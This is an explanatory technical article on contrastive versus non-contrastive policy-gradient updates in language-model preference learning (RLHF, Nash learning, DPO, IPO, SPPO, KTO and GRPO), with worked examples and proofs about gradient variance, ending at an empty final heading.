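# Contrastive and non-contrastive policy-gradient updates in preference learning, and when contrastive estimates have lower variance

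## What is a policy gradient, and how do preferences enter it?

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person, or a model that predicts people's choices, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the chosen one. Many of these algorithms estimate a policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that good responses become more probable. A contrastive update raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other in the same step. A non-contrastive update adjusts the probability of only one response and uses the other for comparison. Both can follow the same gradient on average, but one may estimate it with less noise.

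The best-known setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one stage of the training that follows pretraining, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It is used mostly for style and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, which is why it relies on comparisons.

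### Policies, scores and the gradient

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. For a fixed prompt, it gives every possible response y a probability π(y), the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (the word fragments the model generates one at a time). As a running example, take a news article about a town library and a model that can produce only two summaries of it. Summary A reports that the council met on Tuesday, and summary B reports that it voted to close the library. At the start of training, the model writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1.

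Suppose that a number R(y), the reward, measures how good each response is. The aim is to maximise the expected reward J = Σ π(y)R(y). Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) [∇π(y)/π(y)] = E[R(y) s(y)], where s(y) = ∇log π(y).

The middle step multiplies and divides by π(y). This turns a sum over all possible responses, which are too many to list for a real model, into an average over responses sampled from the model. The vector s(y), called the score of the response, is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest, and it does not measure the response's quality. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) describes REINFORCE as the oldest algorithm of this kind. REINFORCE samples an outcome, multiplies its score by its reward and moves the parameters in the resulting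 direction.

Let the summariser have a single parameter θ, the log-odds of A, so that θ = log(π(A)/π(B)). Differentiating the two log-probabilities gives

s(A) = 1 − π(A) = 0.1 and s(B) = −π(A) = −0.9.

The score is larger in magnitude for the rare summary, B, than for the common one, A. If B has a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0, the policy gradient is 0.9 × 0 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 × (−0.9) = −0.09. Because the gradient is negative, the update lowers θ, which moves probability from A to B.

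The two scores average to nothing: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0. This is no accident of the numbers. For any policy,

E[s(y)] = Σ π(y) [∇π(y)/π(y)] = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because probabilities always sum to one, and whatever one response gains the others must lose. The identity needs the responses to come from π itself. With samples from some other distribution it generally fails.

### Baselines, bias and noise

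The score s(y) has mean zero, so subtracting a constant b from every reward does not change the expected gradient: E[(R(y) − b)s(y)] = E[R(y)s(y)] − bE[s(y)], and the last term is zero. The constant b is called a baseline, though a baseline need not be constant. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) requires only that, for a given prompt, the baseline be independent of the response whose reward it adjusts, so it may depend on other responses to the same prompt.

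What a baseline does change is the noise. A gradient computed from a few samples is an estimate, and it can go wrong in two ways. Its bias is the gap between its mean and the true gradient, and no amount of averaging removes it. Its variance is the expected squared distance between the estimate and its own mean. In the library example, a single sampled summary gives these estimates under four baselines:

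| Baseline b | Estimate if A comes up | Estimate if B comes up | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | −1.80 | −0.09 | 0.3249 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.09 | 0.0729 |
| 0.1 (the mean reward) | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 | 0.0576 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |

All four are unbiased. A bad baseline more than quadruples the variance of the plain estimate, the mean reward trims it by a fifth, and a baseline of 0.9 removes it altogether. (A variance of exactly zero is a quirk of having two responses and one parameter.)

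The best baseline in the example is far from the average reward because it weights each reward by the squared length of its score. Han and Hu give the formula as b* = E[R(y)‖s(y)‖²]/E[‖s(y)‖²]. The rare summary has both the reward and the large score, so it dominates this weighted average. Lehmann gets the ordinary average by treating the score and the reward as independent, which is an approximation. Han and Hu expect something similar to the example in language models, where longer responses tend to have larger scores and length tends to go with reward. The mean reward may therefore be convenient but not nearly optimal as a baseline.

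A noisier gradient estimate needs more samples. Averaging n independent samples leaves the expected gradient unchanged and divides the variance by n, as the *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) notes in its analysis of how many responses to sample per update. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) divide the variance by the squared length of the true gradient to get a noise-to-signal ratio. For the summariser without a baseline, that ratio is 0.0729/0.0081 = 9. Averaging 9 samples therefore reduces the typical error to the size of the gradient, and averaging 900 reduces it to a tenth of that size. The ratio rises as B becomes rarer, and would be 99 if the model wrote B only once in a hundred times.

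Han and Yang found that the ratio typically rises as a policy nears its optimum, sometimes without limit, which slows training or makes it break down. Their exact results concern linear and polynomial control systems, so they don't establish whether language models follow the same pattern. The general link between variance and the amount of data needed is less in doubt. Theorists measure this amount as sample complexity, which *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) defines as the number of sampled trajectories an algorithm needs to learn a policy within a chosen distance of the best one. For a language model, a trajectory is a whole generated response, and each response also needs a judgement.

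### From comparisons to a reward

In preference learning, the reward is built from a preference function p(y ≻ y'), which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) interpret in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. It satisfies p(y ≻ y') = 1 − p(y' ≻ y), and hence p(y ≻ y) = 1/2. Suppose three in four readers prefer summary B, which contains the actual news, to summary A. Then p(B ≻ A) = 0.75.

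The traditional way to turn such judgements into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a number r(y) and assumes that

p(y ≻ y') = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))).

The Bradley–Terry model works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Developers choose the reward model r that makes the recorded human choices most probable. A preference of 75 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.10. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to both rewards does not change any predicted preference. It does not change the expected policy gradient either, because the score has zero mean, but it can add a lot of variance.

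A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that optimises it hard enough will find responses that it overrates. Developers therefore penalise the policy for straying from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The objective becomes

E[r(y)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, implementations include the penalty in the reward, which becomes r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The derivation above still gives the correct gradient, even though it assumed that the reward does not depend on the parameters. Differentiating the penalty's logarithm adds only −τE[s(y)], which is zero.

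This objective has an exact solution, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). In the library example, with the starting model as reference, τ = 1 triples the odds of B from 1:9 to 1:3, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Setting τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, about 59,000, so the model writes B almost every time.

### Preferences as a game

Giving each response a single reward ranks the responses, but a population's preferences may not form a ranking. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three equally large groups of people. One group prefers y₂ to y₁, another prefers y₁ to y₃, and the third prefers y₃ to y₂, while each group is indifferent between the other pairs. Across the population, y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with probability 2/3. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If the group that prefers y₂ to y₁ shrinks even slightly, y₁ gets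 the highest Bradley-Terry reward, and an unpenalised policy that maximises this reward will produce only y₁. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) is based on the same objection to a global ranking.

The alternative that Munos and colleagues propose does without a reward model and treats training as a game. One player chooses a policy π and the other a policy π'. Write p(π ≻ π') for the average of p(y ≻ y') when y comes from π and y' from π'. The player who chose π receives

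p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π'‖π_ref),

and the opponent receives the mirror image, so the two payoffs always sum to one. Each player gains by producing responses that people prefer to the other's, and pays for leaving the reference policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can profit by deviating alone. Munos and colleagues proved that this regularised game has exactly one. The KL terms secure the uniqueness: they make the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains.

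Since the game treats the players alike, both use the same policy at the equilibrium. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) characterises this policy by the condition π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ), where p(y ≻ π) is the chance that y wins against a response drawn from π. The policy appears on both sides because it has to be the best reply to itself. In the three-group example without a penalty, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1/3, and small changes in the group sizes shift it only slightly.

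For the two summaries, B's chance of winning exceeds A's by 0.25 against any opponent, so the condition multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.25/τ). With τ = 0.1, B's probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.58, whereas the Bradley-Terry method made B nearly certain with the same judgements and the same τ. The results differ because the penalty is weighed against a difference in winning probability of 0.25 here and a difference in reward of 1.10 in the Bradley-Terry method, so values of τ do not carry over from one method to the other.

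Algorithms search for this equilibrium by self-play. The current policy generates two responses, y and y', and the reward for y is p(y ≻ y') minus the penalty. The opponent is treated as a fixed copy of the policy, so no gradient flows through the choice of y'. Munos and colleagues also subtract 1/2, the value of a response against itself, as a baseline that doesn't have to be learned. During training, a model supplies p(y ≻ y') instead of human readers. In the summarisation experiments of Calandriello and colleagues, this model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 92,820 examples, while the policy had 770 million parameters.

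### One response or both?

This form of self-play generates two responses and obtains one judgement, but uses only y to compute the gradient. The judgement is just as informative about y', since p(y' ≻ y) = 1 − p(y ≻ y'). Suppose that the summariser produces one A and one B at the start of training, when the penalty is still zero. If A is the sampled response and B is the comparison, the gradient estimate is (0.25 − 0.5) × 0.1 = −0.025. If B is the sampled response and A is the comparison, it is (0.75 − 0.5) × (−0.9) = −0.225. Both estimates move the parameter in the same direction, but the second is nine times as large, even though the summaries and the judgement are the same.

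Calandriello and colleagues call an algorithm contrastive if its gradients flow through both π(y) and π(y'), and they named this property "contrastivity". Lambert uses "contrastive" more broadly, for any loss computed from a comparison of examples, which would also include the loss used to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model. Calandriello and colleagues suggested that contrastive algorithms could be more data-efficient because they use both samples directly. The definitions above let us ask precisely whether, given two responses and one judgement, the gradient should pass through one response or both.

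## How does a contrastive update differ from one that changes only the sampled response?

To write out the two kinds of update, let the log-ratio u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) measure how far training has moved response y from its probability under the reference policy. For two responses y and y' drawn independently from the current policy, both updates use the pair weight

f(y,y') = p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ(u(y) − u(y')).

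The weight is positive when people's preference for y is stronger than the tilt towards y that the policy has already acquired. It changes sign when y and y' trade places. Calandriello and colleagues compared two estimates of the policy gradient built from this weight:

- non-contrastive: s(y) f(y,y')
- contrastive: ½ (s(y) − s(y')) f(y,y')

The self-play update described earlier leaves u(y') out of the weight. Including it does not change the mean, because it acts as a baseline.

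The contrastive estimate is the average of two non-contrastive estimates, one treating y as the sampled response and the other treating y' as the sampled response. The second is s(y')f(y',y), which equals −s(y')f(y,y'), so averaging the two gives the contrastive formula. Since a pair is equally likely to occur in either order, the contrastive and non-contrastive estimates have the same mean. For the two library summaries, the earlier non-contrastive estimates of −0.025 and −0.225 average to a contrastive estimate of −0.125, whichever summary counts as the sample. The policy draws two different summaries 18 per cent of the time, and a pair of identical summaries has a weight of zero, so both kinds of estimate have a mean of −0.0225.

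### One step by hand

With only two responses, whatever one loses the other must gain. A third response makes the difference between the updates visible. Add a summary C, which reports only the library's opening hours, and give each summary its own parameter, or logit, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y). This is a softmax policy. The score of a response is then 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities. If A, B and C start with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3,

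s(A) = (0.4, −0.1, −0.3) and s(B) = (−0.6, 0.9, −0.3).

Suppose the policy draws A and B at the start of training, so that, as before, f(B,A) = 0.25 and f(A,B) = −0.25. A step of size 1 gives:

| Update | Change in logits (A, B, C) | New π(A) | New π(B) | New π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contrastive, B sampled | −0.150, +0.225, −0.075 | 0.561 | 0.136 | 0.303 |
| Non-contrastive, A sampled | −0.100, +0.025, +0.075 | 0.560 | 0.106 | 0.334 |
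| Contrastive | −0.125, +0.125, 0 | 0.562 | 0.120 | 0.318 |

All three steps take about the same probability from A. When A is the sampled response, most of that probability goes to C, although the readers compared A with B. The contrastive step does not change C's logit, because the probability vector appears in both scores and cancels in s(B) − s(A). C gains probability only because the probabilities must still sum to one.

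A language model has no separate logit for each response, so training on one pair can change the probability of many other responses. But if two responses begin with the same words, the gradients for those words are identical and still cancel in s(y) − s(y').

A non-contrastive update can lower a response's probability as well as raise it, as in the second row, where A lost the comparison and its weight was negative.

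### Losses that compare a pair

Most contrastive algorithms start from a loss. Let y⁺ be the preferred response, y⁻ the other, and m = u(y⁺) − u(y⁻) the margin between their log-ratios. The reference policy is fixed, so ∇m = s(y⁺) − s(y⁻). The gradient of any loss that depends on the policy only through m is therefore a scalar multiple of s(y⁺) − s(y⁻), and the choice of loss determines only the scalar.

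Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) gets its loss from the exact solution of the penalised reward problem. That solution implies r(y) = τu(y) plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the constant and gives p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = σ(τm), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. DPO then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, with no separate reward model. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) replaces the logistic curve with a hinge, a loss that falls in a straight line and then stays at zero. Identity Policy Optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the margin and penalises the squared distance from it. The losses, and the weights with which a descent step multiplies s(y⁺) − s(y⁻), are:

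| Method | Loss | Weight | Weight at m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(τm) | τσ(−τm) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − τm) | τ if τm < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO | (m − 1/(2τ))² | 1/τ − 2m | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

The numbers are for τ = 1. How they change with the margin matters more than their overall scale, which a different learning rate would change. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a pair with a fixed label always pushes its two responses further apart. SLiC's weight is zero once the margin reaches 1/τ. IPO's weight reaches zero at 1/(2τ) and then changes sign, so the update lowers the preferred response's probability and raises the other's.

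Expanding the square in the IPO loss gives −m + τm², up to scale and constants. The first term pushes the two responses apart at a constant rate, and the second causes the reversal by pulling the policy back towards the reference more strongly as the margin grows. In Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation runs, IPO and DPO performed similarly when τ was small, but IPO's results worsened much faster as τ grew, as one would expect from the stronger pull.

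The SLiC loss in the table is a later version. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original as a hinge on the plain log-probabilities plus an ordinary language-modelling loss, and only the hinge is contrastive.

### Contrastive does not mean offline

DPO, SLiC and IPO were all designed for a fixed dataset of compared responses, whereas policy gradients usually sample from the current policy. It is easy to run the two distinctions together. Calandriello and colleagues kept them apart in a table of methods, which marks whether each one is contrastive, whether it is online (training on newly generated responses), and whether it mixes the reference policy into its sampling. Rearranged by where the gradient goes, their classification is:

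| Method | Gradient passes through | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a reward model | the sampled response | current policy |
| Self-play | the sampled response | current policy |
| Nash-MD-PG | the sampled response | current policy; the opponent's response comes from a mixture |
| DPO, SLiC, IPO | both responses | fixed dataset |
| Online IPO | both responses | current policy |
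| IPO-MD | both responses | the same mixture for both |

The reward-model method updates in the direction s(y)(r(y) − τu(y)). People's comparisons shaped r, but the update itself involves no second response. Nash-MD-PG, which Munos and colleagues proposed for the preference game, replaces the reward with a comparison:

s(y)(p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τu(y)).

Nash-MD draws the opponent's response y' from a mixture proportional to π(y')^(1−β) π_ref(y')^β. Setting β = 0 gives self-play, and setting β = 1 draws y' from the reference policy alone. IPO-MD applies the IPO loss to two responses from this mixture, so it is off-policy when β is above zero.

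The same loss can have a different objective when the data comes from a different source. IPO on a fixed dataset trains a policy to beat whatever policy produced the data, subject to the penalty. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, so the opponent improves along with the learner, and the goal of training is the Nash equilibrium.

Non-contrastive training can also use fixed data. Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, to a dataset of compared responses. They gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, without using a learned reward model. This method performed as well as DPO on all but the largest of the seven models they tested.

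Each reward in that experiment applies to a single response, but the dataset contains both responses from every pair. If the loss sums over tokens, the two gradients add up to s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) at the first step, before the limit on updates takes effect. A rule that handles responses one at a time can therefore produce a contrastive step when it is applied to both responses in a pair.

### Methods that fall in between

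*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, which updates both responses but gives each its own target. In every round, the current policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each beats the others. SPPO then fits the change in each response's log-probability since the start of the round to η(win rate − 1/2), where η sets the size of the change. A response that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same.

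In SPPO, the descent direction for one response is proportional to s(y)(win rate − 1/2 − u(y)/η). This is the non-contrastive formula with τ replaced by 1/η and the win rate averaged over several opponents instead of measured against one. SPPO also reuses a batch of responses for a whole round, whereas ordinary self-play samples new ones at every step.

When only one labelled pair is available, Wu and colleagues write the loss as (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)². Here a and b are the log-ratios of the winner and loser, each divided by η. In the same notation, they write IPO's loss as (a − b − 1)², which matches the earlier formula with 1/η = 2τ. A little algebra connects the two:

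(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = ½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)².

SPPO's pair loss is therefore half of IPO's contrastive loss plus a term that pushes the sum of the two log-ratios, a + b, toward zero. When a = −b, this extra term has no gradient and both methods move in the same direction. Otherwise, their directions differ. For example, if the winner has reached its target (a = 1/2) and the loser has not moved (b = 0), SPPO lowers only the loser, while IPO still raises the winner and lowers the loser with equal weight.

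The ideal update contains an unknown normalising constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Subtracting one response's log-ratio from another's cancels this constant. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, so it cannot cancel the constant and instead replaces it with η/2. Wu and colleagues attribute SPPO's advantage over IPO partly to SPPO's close connection with the policy gradient. That explanation is incomplete, because IPO also follows the policy gradient on average when its responses come from the current policy, as the next subsection proves.

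Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs, only a label for whether each response is desirable, so n pairs can become 2n examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO's reference point z₀ is the policy's average log-ratio, which is its KL divergence from the reference policy, whereas DPO's is the single rejected response.

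*SLIME* (2026) gives KTO's loss as λ_D(1 − σ(v)) for a desirable response and λ_U σ(v) for an undesirable one. The two λs are adjustable weights, and v is u(y) − z₀ times a constant that controls how quickly the curve flattens. With z₀ held fixed, the descent step is proportional to

+λ_D σ(v)σ(−v) s(y) for a desirable response and −λ_U σ(v)σ(−v) s(y) for an undesirable one.

KTO therefore raises the probability of some responses and lowers that of others, but every term contains only one score. The factor σ(v)σ(−v) peaks at 0.25 when v = 0 and falls to about 0.02 at v = −4, so KTO almost ignores a desirable response whose probability under the policy has become very low. In the corresponding case for DPO, τm = −4, the weight is by contrast 98 per cent of its maximum.

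Some methods train only on good responses. Wu and colleagues describe a 2023 scheme in which the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and ordinary fine-tuning continues on the high-scoring ones. Each retained response contributes s(y) with a positive weight, and the rest contribute nothing. Bad responses lose probability only because the retained ones gain it. When the responses are freshly sampled from the current policy, this update is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for good responses, 0 for bad ones and no baseline. With the mean reward as a baseline, the bad responses would get negative weights.

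A baseline taken from a group of responses can even turn a non-contrastive rule into a contrastive one. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, considered a group of K responses in which k succeed and the rest fail. Without PPO-style clipping, the GRPO gradient is

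√(k(K − k))/K × (average score of the successes − average score of the failures).

One success in four gives a factor of about 0.43. Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO and GRPO share an optimisation direction. This is true for any single pair of a success and a failure. Over many pairs, the total gradients may point in different directions, because DPO weights each pair's difference by its margin while GRPO weights all differences within a group equally.

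A further hybrid uses three responses. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* generalises Online IPO by comparing both y and y' with a third response, y''. The gradient passes through y and y', and its weight is

p(y ≻ y'') − p(y' ≻ y'') − τ(u(y) − u(y')).

The third response serves only as a comparison for the other two, which the update moves in opposite directions. This separates the policy that supplies the opponent from the distribution that supplies the trained pair, but it requires two judgements per pair. With one logit per response and a uniformly sampled pair, the expected step moves each logit directly towards its value in the best reply to the opponent, up to a constant shared by all the logits.

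The same construction gives a contrastive implementation of Nash-MD, the algorithm that Nash-MD-PG approximates with a non-contrastive gradient. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* notes that Nash-MD, IPO-MD and EGPO can all use the IPO framework. Whether an update is contrastive therefore depends on how the gradient is estimated and is not dictated by the game being solved.

### Why Online IPO follows the self-play gradient

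Calandriello and colleagues proved that Online IPO and self-play have the same expected update direction, which is the clearest link between the two families. The proof takes four steps.

Start with one pair, y and y', drawn from the current policy. Let p be the probability that y wins, and let m now stand for u(y) − u(y'), whichever response wins. If y wins, the IPO loss is (m − 1/(2τ))². If y' wins, the margin changes sign and the loss is (−m − 1/(2τ))². Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and expanding gives

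L = m² − (2p − 1)m/τ + 1/(4τ²).

Differentiate with respect to the policy's parameters, but not through the process that drew the responses. Since dL/dm = 2m − (2p − 1)/τ = −(2/τ)f(y,y'), and ∇m = s(y) − s(y'), a descent step moves in the direction

(2/τ) f(y,y')(s(y) − s(y')) = (4/τ) × the contrastive estimate.

This equality holds for every individual pair, before any averaging.

Because y and y' are sampled independently from the same policy, swapping their names shows that E[s(y')f(y,y')] = −E[s(y)f(y,y')]. The contrastive estimate therefore has the same mean over pairs as the non-contrastive one, E[s(y)f(y,y')].

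Finally, simplify that mean and compare it with self-play. The terms −1/2 and τu(y') in the weight are baselines, so they drop out. Averaging p(y ≻ y') over y' gives p(y ≻ π), and what remains is

E[s(y)(p(y ≻ π) − τu(y))].

This is also the self-play gradient, which comes from differentiating p(π ≻ π') − τKL(π‖π_ref) with the opponent π' held fixed.

The two gradients are proportional, and the constant depends on how the loss is written. It is 4/τ for the loss above, which counts both possible outcomes of each comparison. In their appendix, Calandriello and colleagues sum only the terms in which the first response wins. Averaged over all pairs, this halves the loss and gives 2/τ. With τ = 0.1, an Online IPO step under the full loss is on average 40 times as long as a self-play step at the same learning rate. Plain gradient descent would need a learning rate 40 times smaller to compensate,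 but optimisers that rescale their steps by the size of recent gradients remove much of the difference.

Equal expected gradients do not guarantee similar training runs. After tuning, Calandriello and colleagues chose τ = 1 for Online IPO and τ = 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG. The comparison is imperfect because their Nash-MD-PG used a mixed opponent with β = 0.125, but IPO-MD with the same β also worked best at τ = 1. The proposition does not cover noise in the gradient estimates, and the contrastive estimate may have lower variance.

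Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, observed a closer relationship. They studied a pairwise version of REINFORCE that draws two responses, records a single win or loss, and multiplies s(y) − s(y') by the pair weight, with that 0-or-1 outcome in place of p. Apart from clipping, which caps the size of the weight, and a constant factor, this is the gradient of Online IPO on the same sample. The earlier proposition equates two averages, whereas this identity holds draw by draw. (Their printed IPO loss has the target p/(2τ), which is right if p records a win as +1 and a loss as −1. With 1 and 0 the target should be (p − 1/2)/τ.)

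Tiapkin and colleagues interpret the pairwise estimate as a leave-one-out policy gradient with a group of two, in which each response's baseline is the other's reward. For an exact match, a response's reward must be its average win rate against both members of the pair, including itself, minus τ times its log-ratio. The difference between the two rewards is then (p − 1/2) − τ(u(y) − u(y')), which is the pair weight. They also used this identity to apply their convergence guarantees for self-play to Online IPO. The guarantees require regularity conditions on the policy and a strong enough penalty.

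### Why online DPO is different

Running DPO on fresh samples does not make it equivalent to self-play. Weighting the two outcomes by p and 1 − p, as before, gives a descent step of

τ(p − σ(τm))(s(y) − s(y')).

Online IPO has p − 1/2 − τm in the corresponding place. At the start of training m is zero, so both expressions equal p − 1/2 and the two methods move in the same direction. Their updates diverge as the margins grow. IPO's term τm is a part that depends on y minus a part that depends on y', so averaging over the opponent leaves exactly the KL penalty on y. The logistic function in DPO does not split this way, so DPO's average is not the gradient of the penalised game.

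In the example of the two library summaries, with p(B ≻ A) = 0.75 and τ = 1, Online IPO stops when the margin in favour of B reaches 0.25, which raises B's probability from 0.1 to about 0.125. Online DPO stops when σ(m) = 0.75, at a margin of 1.10, which raises B's probability to 0.25. This is the solution of the Bradley-Terry reward problem, which Calandriello and colleagues proved is always a stationary point of online DPO when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also proved that, with two responses, the game's equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if people are evenly split. There are exceptions with more responses. For example, in a symmetric cycle with a uniform reference policy, both methods can stop at the uniform policy.

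Online DPO nevertheless has its own non-contrastive counterpart. Swapping the responses changes the sign of the weight p − σ(τm), as it does for IPO's weight, so the same exchange argument shows that s(y)(p − σ(τm)) has the same mean as ½(s(y) − s(y'))(p − σ(τm)). For either algorithm, removing the gradient through the second response leaves the expected update unchanged if both responses come independently from the current policy.

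## When is the contrastive estimate less noisy than the non-contrastive one from the same pair?

The contrastive estimate is never noisier than the non-contrastive one if y and y' are independent draws from the current policy and the verdict does not depend on which response the judge sees first. Calandriello and colleagues proved this in an appendix, but only under an extra condition on the scores and pair weights. A short argument proves the same result without that condition. With the condition, the contrastive estimate's variance is at most half that of the non-contrastive estimate.

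### The published condition

Calandriello and colleagues minimise a loss, so their estimates have the opposite sign to the ones given earlier, which makes no difference to the variance. They define

X₁ = −s(y)f(y,y') and X₂ = s(y')f(y,y').

X₁ is the non-contrastive estimate, X₂ is the same estimate with the two responses exchanged, and the contrastive estimate is their average, as before.

The variance of an average depends on how its parts vary together. Their covariance, Cov(X₁,X₂), is the expected dot product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when X₁ and X₂ tend to err in the same direction and negative when they tend to err in opposite directions. Then

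Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ¼(Var X₁ + Var X₂ + 2Cov(X₁,X₂)) = ½(Var X₁ + Cov(X₁,X₂)).

The second step uses the fact that X₁ and X₂ have equal variance, because a pair is equally likely to occur in either order.

Write g = E[s(y)f(y,y')] for the policy gradient. X₁ and X₂ both have mean −g, so

Cov(X₁,X₂) = −E[s(y)·s(y')f(y,y')²] − ‖g‖².

Proposition D.1 of Calandriello and colleagues states that if

E[s(y)·s(y')f(y,y')²] ≥ 0,

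then the contrastive variance is no larger than the non-contrastive variance. The dot product s(y)·s(y') is positive when a change of parameters that makes one response more probable tends to do the same for the other. The condition therefore asks that, in the pairs with large weights, the two scores should on balance point the same way. Their proof also gives a slightly weaker requirement, that this expectation plus ‖g‖² be non-negative, which is the same as asking for a covariance of zero or less.

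The reasoning comes from antithetic variates, a method that *A new Monte Carlo technique* (1956) introduced for estimating averages by random sampling. The method combines two estimates that tend to err in opposite directions. For example, to estimate the average of x² for x between 0 and 1, one can draw x at random and average x² with (1 − x)². When one is too large, the other is usually too small, and the result has one eighth of the variance of averaging x² over two independent draws. *Variance reduction*, a university text on simulation, derives the general rule that the sum of two quantities varies less when they are negatively correlated than when they are independent.

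In the x² example, evaluating (1 − x)² takes as much work as squaring a fresh random number. The method therefore helps only if it beats two independent draws, which requires a negative covariance. With a pair of responses, X₂ requires no further response or judgement once the policy has generated y and y' and the judge has compared them. The contrastive estimate therefore only has to be less noisy than X₁ alone, and a negative covariance is sufficient for that but not necessary.

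### Why the condition is stronger than necessary

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how large a covariance can be:

Cov(X₁,X₂) ≤ √(Var X₁ × Var X₂) = Var X₁.

Substituting this into the formula for the contrastive variance gives ½(Var X₁ + Cov(X₁,X₂)) ≤ Var X₁. This holds for any policy, any value of τ and any preference function that satisfies p(y ≻ y') = 1 − p(y' ≻ y). Calandriello and colleagues remark that the two variances depend in a complicated way on the policy's parameters and the preference model. Their remark applies to the size of the difference between the variances, but not to its sign.

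The same result follows from the Rao-Blackwell theorem, which also gives the size of the difference. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the method for policy gradients. It replaces an unbiased estimate with its average over some of the randomness that went into it, holding the rest fixed. The mean stays the same and the variance cannot rise.

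Here we average the non-contrastive estimate over the order of the pair. Suppose we know which two responses the policy generated but not which of them is y. Each order has probability ½, so the average is (X₁ + X₂)/2, which is the contrastive estimate.

*Rao-Blackwellized Stochastic Gradients for Discrete Distributions* (2018) proves that such averaging cannot raise the variance by splitting the original variance into two parts: the variance that remains after averaging, and the variance that averaging removes. For a preference pair, the part removed is

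Var(non-contrastive) − Var(contrastive) = ¼E[‖s(y) + s(y')‖² f(y,y')²].

The reduction in variance cannot be negative, because a squared length cannot be negative. It is zero only if s(y) = −s(y') in every pair with non-zero weight. It comes mainly from pairs with a large weight whose scores do not cancel when added. The inequality also holds separately for every direction in parameter space, so it still holds if the parameters are rescaled by fixed amounts.

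*ViRA* (2026), a paper on training agents that work from images, proves a closely related result. Its method makes several attempts at each of several versions of an input. It can combine attempts across versions by matching them by number, the first attempt at one version with the first at another, or by averaging over all combinations. *ViRA* shows that averaging never raises the variance of the gradient in any direction, and leaves it unchanged only if the estimate does not depend on the matching. Averaging a preference pair over its two orders is a smaller version of the same operation.

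The only property of f that either argument uses is that it changes sign when the two responses are swapped. The weights in online DPO and online SLiC also have this property, so removing the gradient through the second response cannot reduce the variance for those algorithms either.

Since X₁ and X₂ have the same variance, giving each a weight of one half yields the lowest variance of any weights that sum to one.

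### How much noise the second gradient removes

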